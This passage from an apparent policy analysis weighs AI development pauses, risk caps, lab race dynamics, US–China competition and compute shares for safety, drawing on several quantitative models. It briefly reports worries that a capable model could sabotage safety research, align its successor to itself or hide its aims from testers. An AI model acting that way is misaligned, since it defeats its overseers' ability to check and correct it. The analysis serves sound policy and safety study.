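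Even that depends on the policy, because the AI Futures Project gave its 40 percent estimate for a cap on risk, not a pause. When Gan simulates a cap that delays development by a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 64.5 percent. If safety research were 50 percent more productive, a cap with the same delay would lower it to about 15 percent. Someone who takes the 40 percent estimate literally should therefore expect safety research to be more productive than Gan does, although a better-designed cap might also explain some of the difference.

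Many people would start from a much lower risk than 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the pause reduces the total hazard by the same proportion as in the 75 percent case, it lowers a 25 percent risk to 10 percent, a 10 percent risk to about 4 percent, and a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent. The same year of delay then lowers the risk by 15, 6 or 3 percentage points instead of 35.

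### If safety research is more or less productive

In the formula behind the four steps, halving the yield raises the chance of catastrophe with the pause from 40 percent to 57 percent. Cutting the yield to a quarter raises it to 67 percent. The pause still reduces risk as long as the yield is more than about 2 percent of the fitted value, because the model in use at the start of takeoff is nearly harmless, so waiting with it adds little risk.

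Gan also compares six policies, and the table gives the chance of catastrophe under each. The first, full speed, leaves a 75 percent chance in every column. Each of the others delays some milestone by a year.

| Policy | Quarter of the fitted yield | Half | Fitted yield | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move compute from customers to safety, same pace | 68 | 60 | 46 | 34 |
| Pause for 12 months, research compute goes to safety | 54 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
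| Pause for 12 months, all compute goes to customers | 69 | 67 | 63 | 58 |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | 60 | 40 | 16 | 7 |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87 | 81 | 68 | 55 |
| Cap on monthly risk | 99.5 | 96 | 64.5 | 15 |

The risk that remains after a pause depends heavily on how the company uses the freed compute. At the fitted yield, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the company moves that compute into safety research and 63 percent if it gives all of it to customers.

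The cap on monthly risk does worst when safety research is weak, although it is the only policy in the table that limits danger directly. It slows the company late in takeoff, when the models in use are already dangerous, and the company then spends months close to the limit. At the fitted yield, the cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Thirty months at that level add up to 1.476, which means a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than full speed produces in 18 months. A limit on the total over the whole period, which Gan mentions as an alternative, would prevent this buildup.

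The comparison changes if weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous. When Gan leaves the models themselves just as dangerous but halves the yield of research, the chance of catastrophe at full speed rises to 93.5 percent. The cap of 0.0492 then reduces it to 88 percent, with a delay of almost 33 months.

The yield also affects whether a regulator can promise both that cap and a delay of at most a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month (a rate can exceed 1), 57 times the cap. Bringing it under the cap takes about 5.8 halvings of that risk. At the fitted yield, each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute on safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If the yield is less than 57 percent of the fitted value, 30 months are too few even if the company puts all its compute into safety.

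Gan finds a policy that lets the company keep both promises if the yield is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. The company spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original 18-month schedule while putting all its spare compute into safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that yield and 2 percent at the fitted yield. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. A company that depends on revenue from customers could hardly do this by itself.

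If the regulator can rule out yields below the fitted value, a cheaper version is enough. Companies then study safety for only seven and a half months and serve customers for the rest of takeoff, which costs them 4.1 percent of five-year value and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at the fitted yield. Evidence that safety research works would therefore be worth a lot of money to the companies, and it would also make a strict cap easier to promise.

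Estimates of the yield differ greatly. In 2022, McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research would lower a 50 percent risk by about one percentage point. This yield removes 2.9 percent of the total hazard in a year, whereas Gan's fitted yield removes 64 percent. At McAleese's rate, the 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 percent to 74.7 percent. The comparison is rough because McAleese was averaging over perhaps 50 years of work, starting with much weaker models. Neither yield is a measurement, and the estimated benefit of a year's pause ranges from 0.3 to 35 percentage points.

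### Whether researchers need the strongest models

The fitted yield is the same throughout takeoff, but the AI Futures Project argues that later time is worth more, because haste is more dangerous then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. It therefore prefers a cap on risk to fixed shares of compute, which add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. McAleese similarly argues that as superintelligence approaches, researchers can be more confident that they are studying the kind of system that will matter, so less of their work is wasted.

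Gan tests this by moving a 12-month pause to different points in takeoff. During the pause, the company puts its research compute into safety, then returns to its original schedule. If the yield is constant and safety knowledge keeps its full value, pausing immediately is best and leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing immediately is still best even if the yield triples by the end of takeoff. If half of what researchers learn from the first model no longer applies to the final one, waiting about two months is best, but the gain is negligible.

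Waiting to pause is clearly better only if the yield triples and half the knowledge is lost. In that case, the best time to start the pause is a little after nine months, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. The gain is small because the company takes its earlier steps without the extra protection, and because waiting with a stronger model is more dangerous. With a constant yield and the usual amount of safety research, a short pause does more harm than good if it starts after 15.9 months, because by then the current model is very dangerous and there is little left to protect against.

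This counts against Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. But a threefold rise in the yield may be too small to test that advice. Amodei's comparison of 2023's models to bacteria implies a much larger difference between weak and strong models. If the models at the start of takeoff also lack the faults that matter later, an early pause would teach researchers little. Researchers could test this now by checking whether the methods that made one generation of models safer still work on the next.

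### Whether AI can do the research

In Gan's model, extra compute speeds up safety research only modestly. Moving all of a company's compute into safety multiplies the safety share by 20 but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of learning comes from watching the company's models in use, which needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

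Those assumptions suit a laboratory where people do the research. If AI systems can do safety research, more compute means more researchers, so adding compute could help much more. In a version where safety research benefits from compute growth, a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 20 percent.

Anthropic's project, in which its models outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem, is good evidence that AI can do some safety research, but it gives little indication of how much risk that research removes. The models had a score to improve, and nobody knows how far a better score on that problem reduces the chance of losing control. Many other safety problems have no reliable score at all. For instance, researchers cannot tell whether a model is hiding its aims by counting correct answers.

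The most capable model for safety research may also not be one that people can trust. The AI Futures Project warns that a sufficiently capable model could sabotage AI research and align the next model to itself. If that happened in safety research, developers would believe they had reduced the hazard when they had not, and they might end a pause as a result. One of the group's proposals would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research, which would delay when sabotage becomes possible. The proposal would ideally exempt safety research, which would give safety researchers better tools but also give the newest models a chance to influence the work meant to keep them under control.

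Safety research can also speed up the development of stronger models, since a method that makes a model follow instructions makes it more useful. Gan finds that if a fifth of the compute spent on safety has this effect, the pause leaves a 26 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 20 percent. The pause is still well worth having.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

In Gan's model, a pause can be safer when chips bought during it speed up progress afterwards, so Bostrom's warning that such progress could become explosive does not hold in every case. Suppose again that safety research achieves nothing and the company pauses for the first 12 months of takeoff. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard. But compute has quadrupled by the end of the pause, so takeoff finishes only 5.2 months late, and the company spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. This reduces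 the hazard by 0.201, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent.

A pause that starts after 12.8 months has no such benefit. The company by then holds a more dangerous model, and the exposure during the pause is greater than the exposure it avoids by moving faster afterwards.

The result also assumes that a company advancing twice as fast doubles its step risk per month. Because it takes half as long, its total step risk stays the same. If advancing twice as fast quadrupled the monthly step risk, the total would double, and the extra speed after a pause could be a serious danger. This seems plausible for the end of takeoff, because engineers who cover half the scale in three months would have little time to understand one model before training the next.

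The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last for years and leave enough unused compute for a very fast takeoff once they end. A pause in one country would probably last a year at most, so less unused compute would build up. But a company could also accumulate other advantages during a pause. Even if it had to use all its compute to serve customers, its engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and it might generate training data for later use. McAleese adds that cheaper and more powerful hardware lets more groups build dangerous systems, including some that cannot afford a safety team.

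The extra compute a company gains during a pause is useful if the company returns to its old schedule instead of rushing to make up the delay. After a year's pause, it can follow that schedule with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, which leaves the rest for safety research and customers. A pause should therefore come with a limit on the pace of development afterwards.

### The climb to Armageddon

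A more radical objection is that safety work could make the eventual disaster worse. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument that AI safety measures may work in the same way has four premises:

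- AI will certainly fail at some point. They count an event that is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

The argument does not apply to safety measures in general. For example, sterilising surgical instruments does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

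Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimists' hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the one before, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. AI could strengthen safety measures and the ability to cause damage equally, but the balance between them would still fluctuate, and a brief lapse in safety would be enough for a very powerful system to cause disaster.

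Other people would rather limit the damage after a failure than try to prevent every failure. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles and is even harder, since nobody can bring back the dead. These measures may also change the timing of failures. If some failures come much earlier and others much later, the average harm can rise, because the later ones are much worse.

The remaining reply, which they call holism, is that we shouldn't focus on the first failure. People might learn from it, or AI's benefits might outweigh it. Or suppose a terrorist is going to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. The philosophers answer that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for each climb in a series. They also doubt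 that anyone can be sure a final AI catastrophe is coming whatever people do.

The argument holds even if failure is not certain. Suppose that without a safety measure AI causes a disaster of size 1, and with the measure it causes either a disaster of size 10 or none. The measure does more harm than good if the chance of the larger disaster is above one in ten. A measure that could postpone failure until AI is far more powerful therefore has to prevent failure altogether in most cases to do more good than harm.

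But preventing failure does not require perfect safety. A hazard that stays at 1 percent a year makes failure almost certain within five centuries, but one that starts at 1 percent and halves every year never adds up to more than 2 percent, however long people use AI. The argument therefore fails if safety can improve fast enough, relative to the danger, to keep the total hazard small. Gan also compares AI development to a climb in which the expedition acclimatises at base camp before following its usual schedule. In that comparison, the climber can reach the summit, where the danger ends. Whether safety work resembles chalk or acclimatisation depends largely on whether the danger is temporary.

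The argument also weakens once a failure would kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of damage, their reasoning applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall may be fatal. Beyond that height, delaying the fall at least gives people more years of life. They doubt that the damage from AI has a maximum, since AI could torture people forever as well as kill them.

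The argument's greatest weakness is its assumption that an early failure makes the later one less severe. When a climber without chalk falls, the climb is over, but AI developers still have their strongest models after an accident and can continue from there. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within two months of the attack on Hugging Face, although that attack was far too small to count as a failure in the philosophers' sense. If development continues after a small disaster, people who refused safety measures suffer that disaster and still face the large one. The argument works only if the early failure stops development or makes developers much more careful.

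The argument also doesn't count against a pause, which keeps AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. The argument does count against safety work that mainly lets a company move on to a stronger model. For example, engineers might train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests without finding out why it misbehaved. If the cause is still there, the company will build a more powerful model with the same fault, having lost the small failures that could have revealed it.

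## Work out what rivals will do

Gan's takeoff model follows a single company and represents its rivals only by a limit on how long the company may wait. Once rivals can respond, a company may have good reason to race even if it and all its rivals would prefer to be careful.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple version of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

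A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to the team, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at

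s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if µ is at least en. With three teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes a third of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 33 percent. In both cases every team is doing the best it can, given what the others do.

Adding teams raises the danger here because each team is less likely to win and so to benefit from its own precautions. More information also raises the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster in percent, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

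| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 |
| Only its own | 33 | 67 |
| Everyone's | 42 | 67 |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team cuts safety if the second-strongest is close behind.

Both effects have exceptions. Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team that takes risks then rarely wins. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Public information can also be safer than private information when capability matters little and the teams are not very hostile. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if everyone's capability is public and 78 percent if each team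 knows only its own.

The teams in this model choose their safety level only once. Real laboratories can watch one another for years and change course, which gives them a chance to reward restraint.

### When two companies can hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero while the more capable company is at or below the threshold, and can increase the further that company goes above it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

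Until then, a company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's. Development costs nothing. The companies care only about their own profits, so the model is a test of whether selfish companies would slow down without a government.

The two companies may follow what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile. A company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, which may be zero, and then stops until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the two are level at the threshold, they move with it at its speed, g. If they are level but somewhat above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are too far above it, the losses from waiting would outweigh the benefits, so both race on.

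The model is in equilibrium when neither company can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Whether restraint is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising hazard. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with what a company gives up by slowing from full speed to g:

- If both companies slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss.
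- If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α.

When the effective hazard is below the first amount, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, at least if companies respond only to their current positions. Above the second amount, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

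In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3. The two limits are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.2 against its rival's 0.1. The table gives the value of the leader's future profits per unit of its current profit rate. The first and last values are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the middle one follows from their formulas.

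| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.345 |
| Slows to the threshold's speed | Catches up, then slows too | 0.370 |
| Slows until the rival catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |

The rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. During that time the leader earns 0.150, and its profit stays level because its own progress and the rival's cancel out. The period after that is worth 0.220 if both companies slow down and 0.189 if both race. The leader should slow down if it expects its rival to do the same, and race if it doesn't, although the danger is identical in both cases.

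Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, but it may never eliminate the racing equilibrium. As g approaches 1, a company gives up less by slowing down. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero at the threshold, racing also becomes less dangerous, because a racing company moves beyond the threshold more slowly. With the profit and discount rates in the example, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if the hazard rises by no more than 4 per unit of distance. If the hazard jumps as soon as a company crosses the threshold, fast enough safety progress makes racing unprofitable.

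Restraint is also harder if companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. If the hazard is in the middle range and never gets too high, restraint works only when this delay is short, because a company that secretly raced could otherwise build a lasting lead before its rival responded. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing independent evaluators in each company could help by revealing progress sooner.

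The earlier warning about information applies to the one-time race, where knowing a rival's strength helps a team decide how much safety to give up. In a long race, that knowledge has the opposite effect because it lets a company respond when its rival speeds up, which gives the rival a reason not to. Today's laboratories are closer to the long race.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that both companies know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross it. Nobody knows either of these things about real AI. A company that thinks the danger is small will want to race even if its rival has correctly concluded that both should slow down.

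### What the prize adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) adds competing laboratories to the takeoff model. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them hoped to gain. They compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of takeoff. A laboratory that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three arrive at the same time.

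Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts it. For N laboratories the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, ordinary impatience adds 0.25 percentage points to this hurdle. Another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The prize adds 7.5 points. A laboratory therefore refuses to wait a month unless that would reduce the total hazard by about 0.083. An industry that decided as one would wait for a reduction of 0.0025.

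| Case | Compute for capability research (percent) | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| One rule for all three | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| Two laboratories race | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
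| Four or five laboratories race | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

These results don't prove that the prize drives the real race. Gan took the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's example, assumed that laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and adjusted κ until racing laboratories would choose that share. The prize has to be a strong motive in the model because little else could explain why anyone would race at such high risk. Real laboratories may race because they think the risk is much lower.

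The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Removing the prize's reward for speed first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it once the laboratories already count all the danger they create closes only the last 39 percent. The two figures average 65 percent, and that average falls to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. It seems safe to conclude only that both causes matter and reinforce each other.

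### How large the leads are

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his November essay, estimates the usual gap between the leading US laboratories at a few months or less, and their usual lead over China at no more than six to 12 months. Amodei is a company head with a stake in the matter. ChinaTalk estimates the lead over China at six to seven months, which is at the lower end of his range.

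First place among the American companies also seems hard to hold. In September, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. By 18 November, Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, which it says ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In Gan's model, arriving six weeks after two equally fast rivals lowers a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 percent, and arriving a full year late lowers it to 17 percent. If early arrival mattered twice as much, the six-week delay would lower the chance to 29 percent. A delay of weeks therefore seems to do a company little harm unless the market rewards early arrival much more strongly than Gan assumes, but a year's delay would be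 a serious sacrifice for a company acting alone.

A company can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation only until open models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up with its closed ones. A six-month lead over open models therefore protects people for only six months. The strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, and as long as that is so, open models must trail the American frontier by at least as much as China's best models do.

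Openness can also slow a race. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability results immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But laboratories now keep much of their research private and publish the rest late, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### A careful developer at the front

Anthropic justifies its existence partly by arguing that others will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. Zvi reads *The Adolescence of Technology* as a commitment to race for this reason. Amodei adds in his November essay that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

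The argument works best if only the winner's care matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 40 percent without the careful company. If the company joins the race, it has a one in three chance of winning, and the risk if it wins is 20 percent. If its rivals behave as before, the overall risk falls to 33 percent. But if the added competition raises the rivals' risk from 40 to more than 50 percent, joining makes the world less safe. So to defend its part in the race, a company must consider how its rivals will react, as well as whether it is more careful than they are.

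The argument is weaker if any leading laboratory can cause the catastrophe, as in Gan's model. In that model, the risk is 75 percent when three laboratories race and 53 percent when two do. If the third laboratory stays but cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk is 57 percent. Staying and slowing down therefore does no more good than closing. Any advantage in staying would have to come from things the model leaves out, such as safety methods that rivals adopt.

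Gan also leaves out what would happen to a laboratory's chips and researchers if it shut down. Rivals would take over many of them, so shutting down would probably reduce the danger by less than the comparison suggests. This is a good reply for an existing company, but it doesn't justify founding another one.

A better reason to lead comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger depends on the most capable AI in existence. If the second-placed company stops, the danger stays the same, so only the leader can reduce it by slowing down alone. A careful company therefore has a reason to want first place, provided that it slows down when it gets there instead of racing on to protect its position.

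### Whether slowing down hands the lead to China

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with President Trump that whoever wins in AI wins overall. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because the United States tightened its chip controls and made it harder for Chinese laboratories to copy American models. In the other, China is close to the frontier, and Anthropic fears a destabilising race between near-equals.

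The argument often assumes that China would keep its present speed if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk disagrees because Chinese laboratories save effort by following closely behind American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and use similar training data at lower cost. If this help is worth six months of progress and American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

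Holding back finished models does not slow research inside the companies, though, so it would do little to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Limiting the compute that companies use for research would address such incidents, but ChinaTalk expects the US would lose a chunk of its lead. The loss may be smaller than the cut in compute suggests, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. In Gan's model, halving the compute for capability research extends takeoff only from 18 months to 22 months.

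*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts less weight on the gap in months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, extra compute provides extra researchers and experiments, and lets a country use more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack considers three ways this advantage could fail: China might pool its compute while American companies cannot, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The first seems especially important for a voluntary slowdown, because the ninefold advantage is much smaller for each company when divided among several competitors, and antitrust law makes it hard for them to pool their compute.

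In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions what the lead is for. He asks which capabilities matter, how large a lead must be, how long it must last, and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also count. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a serious problem for anyone who would accept a high risk of losing control in order to stay ahead, because a country that wins with an AI it can't control has not gained the power it was racing for.

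A bigger lead may not make Washington more willing to slow down either. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people there how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December opinion column in the Hindustan Times, claims that the American lead is widening. If Qian is right, officials will keep saying that the country must get further ahead first, however large the lead becomes. A government could avoid this by stating in advance what lead it considers sufficient.

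Competition with China still limits how far American companies can slow down. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research, but by his own estimate the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. American companies could gain that much time without falling behind only if China also slowed, because it had less to copy, was held back by chip controls or agreed to slow down. Agreement looks distant. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself, and that the problem can be managed.

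The limit also applies more to a whole country than to a single company. When one American laboratory slows down by a few weeks, its American rivals preserve the country's lead. So a company can't use China as a reason to refuse a short delay that would only set it back against those rivals.

### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei says the "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving other companies a reason to adopt them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry.

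Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has seen a similar effect with customers and the media. This is plausible in an industry that competes hard for researchers, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. Zvi likes the idea and thinks it usually does good, but he worries that candidates may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

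Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is the clearest public case of one company following another's practice. Zvi calls the commitment excellent but reports that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. So competition can quickly lead companies to promise a practice, but they may not carry out the parts that work against their interests.

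Slowing down is harder to spread this way, because a company that slows down gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. In September, Hassabis called the direction of Amodei's plan correct, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases came before Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, so they were not a response to it, but they show that a rival can endorse a slower pace and keep launching models.

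Better safety practice may even encourage laboratories to go faster. When all three laboratories in Gan's model have to raise the share they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. They can do this because they have no revenue from customers in the model, which exaggerates the effect. The chance of catastrophe still falls substantially, from 75 to 54 percent, but a common rule on speed with the same safety share would cut it to 4 percent. A race to the top that fully succeeds in raising safety effort could therefore leave most of the danger in place.

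Critics, including ControlAI in its account of Anthropic's founding, also say that safety-minded laboratories have sped up the race. According to Karpf, Anthropic is preparing to list on the stock market, has had two consecutive profitable quarters and tells investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company that successful attracts money and talent to the field and forces its rivals to respond, whatever its founders intended.

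Amodei admits much of this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, but that its record supports the strategy overall. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The record can't settle the matter by itself, because it doesn't show how fast other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

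Zvi concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practice, and drawing other companies into both. He considers this a bad tradeoff because even the best practices Anthropic promotes fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He also points out that a company can set an example from second or joint first place. Amodei concedes this but thinks the effect is weaker from there.

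A company doesn't need the best model on the market to publish safety methods, hire people who care about them or give evaluators access. If a short delay made it lose first place, it would therefore lose only part of its influence over safety practice. It may also be able to regain the lead soon if its rivals are within a few months of it.

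## Divide staff, computing power and lead time

A developer that can accept a delay of a few weeks still has to decide how to use that time. The same engineers could study a model's faults or improve its successor, and the same chips could run safety experiments or serve customers.

### A plan for an imagined developer

Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research worked through these choices for an imaginary responsible company that he calls Magma. He offers *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) as an informal summary of a worldview, not as polished advice, but he is unusually specific about when priorities should change. Magma's overall aim is to reduce extreme risks, and Clymer describes three outcomes it could work towards:

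- **Human researcher obsolescence.** Magma automates both AI development and safety work, so its human technical staff can retire.
- **A long coordinated pause.** The frontier developers stop together for a substantial time, for example more than four months.
- **Self-destruction.** Magma deliberately lets other developers overtake it.

Magma's priorities depend on whether AI has begun to speed up AI software research meaningfully. Until then, Clymer wants the company to scale up its models aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation. That means raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to have AI systems do safety research, and preparing extreme security.

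The case for this order is that weaker models can do less damage, and a company that falls behind early will have little influence later. Human researchers may also produce far less safety research now than AI could produce in a few years, so it makes sense for them to prepare for AI to do that research. Once AI speeds up research, there is less reason to hurry, because each new model is more dangerous and extra time achieves more when AI can do part of the safety work.

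But aggressive scaling leaves less time to prepare. If the acceleration is 24 months away at an ordinary pace and 16 months away at full speed, a company that hurries loses a third of the time it had to secure its computers. It may also notice the change late. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter critical of Anthropic, METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. If a doubling counts as meaningful, Anthropic had already reached the point at which Magma would change its priorities. The summer's break-ins suggest that the industry reached that point before its security was ready.

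### What a safety share is a share of

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues set the best-known target for safety spending. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Their target includes work on reducing bias and defending society against misuse, so a company could meet it while spending little on preventing loss of control.

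In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never provided the promised amount.

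Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as the company's compute grew. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of today's compute is 10 percent of next year's and just over 1 percent of what it has after four years. A promise to spend a fixed fraction of each year's compute would avoid this.

In 2026 OpenAI reportedly shifted 5 to 10 percent of its compute towards safety. That share does not include the compute it uses to monitor its own models. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the monitored inference (running an existing model). If monitored inference took up 30 percent of a company's compute, monitoring would use 6 percent of the total. Monitoring mainly reduces the danger from models already running, whereas safety research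 also protects against later ones.

These figures can be compared using Gan's takeoff model. The company in the model initially devotes 55 percent of its compute to research, including 5 percent to safety, so a third of its research compute is about 18 percent of the total. The table uses Gan's fitted yield and assumptions about how quickly researchers learn.

| Safety share of all compute | Speed of safety research | Share of later danger left after a year |
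|---|---|---|
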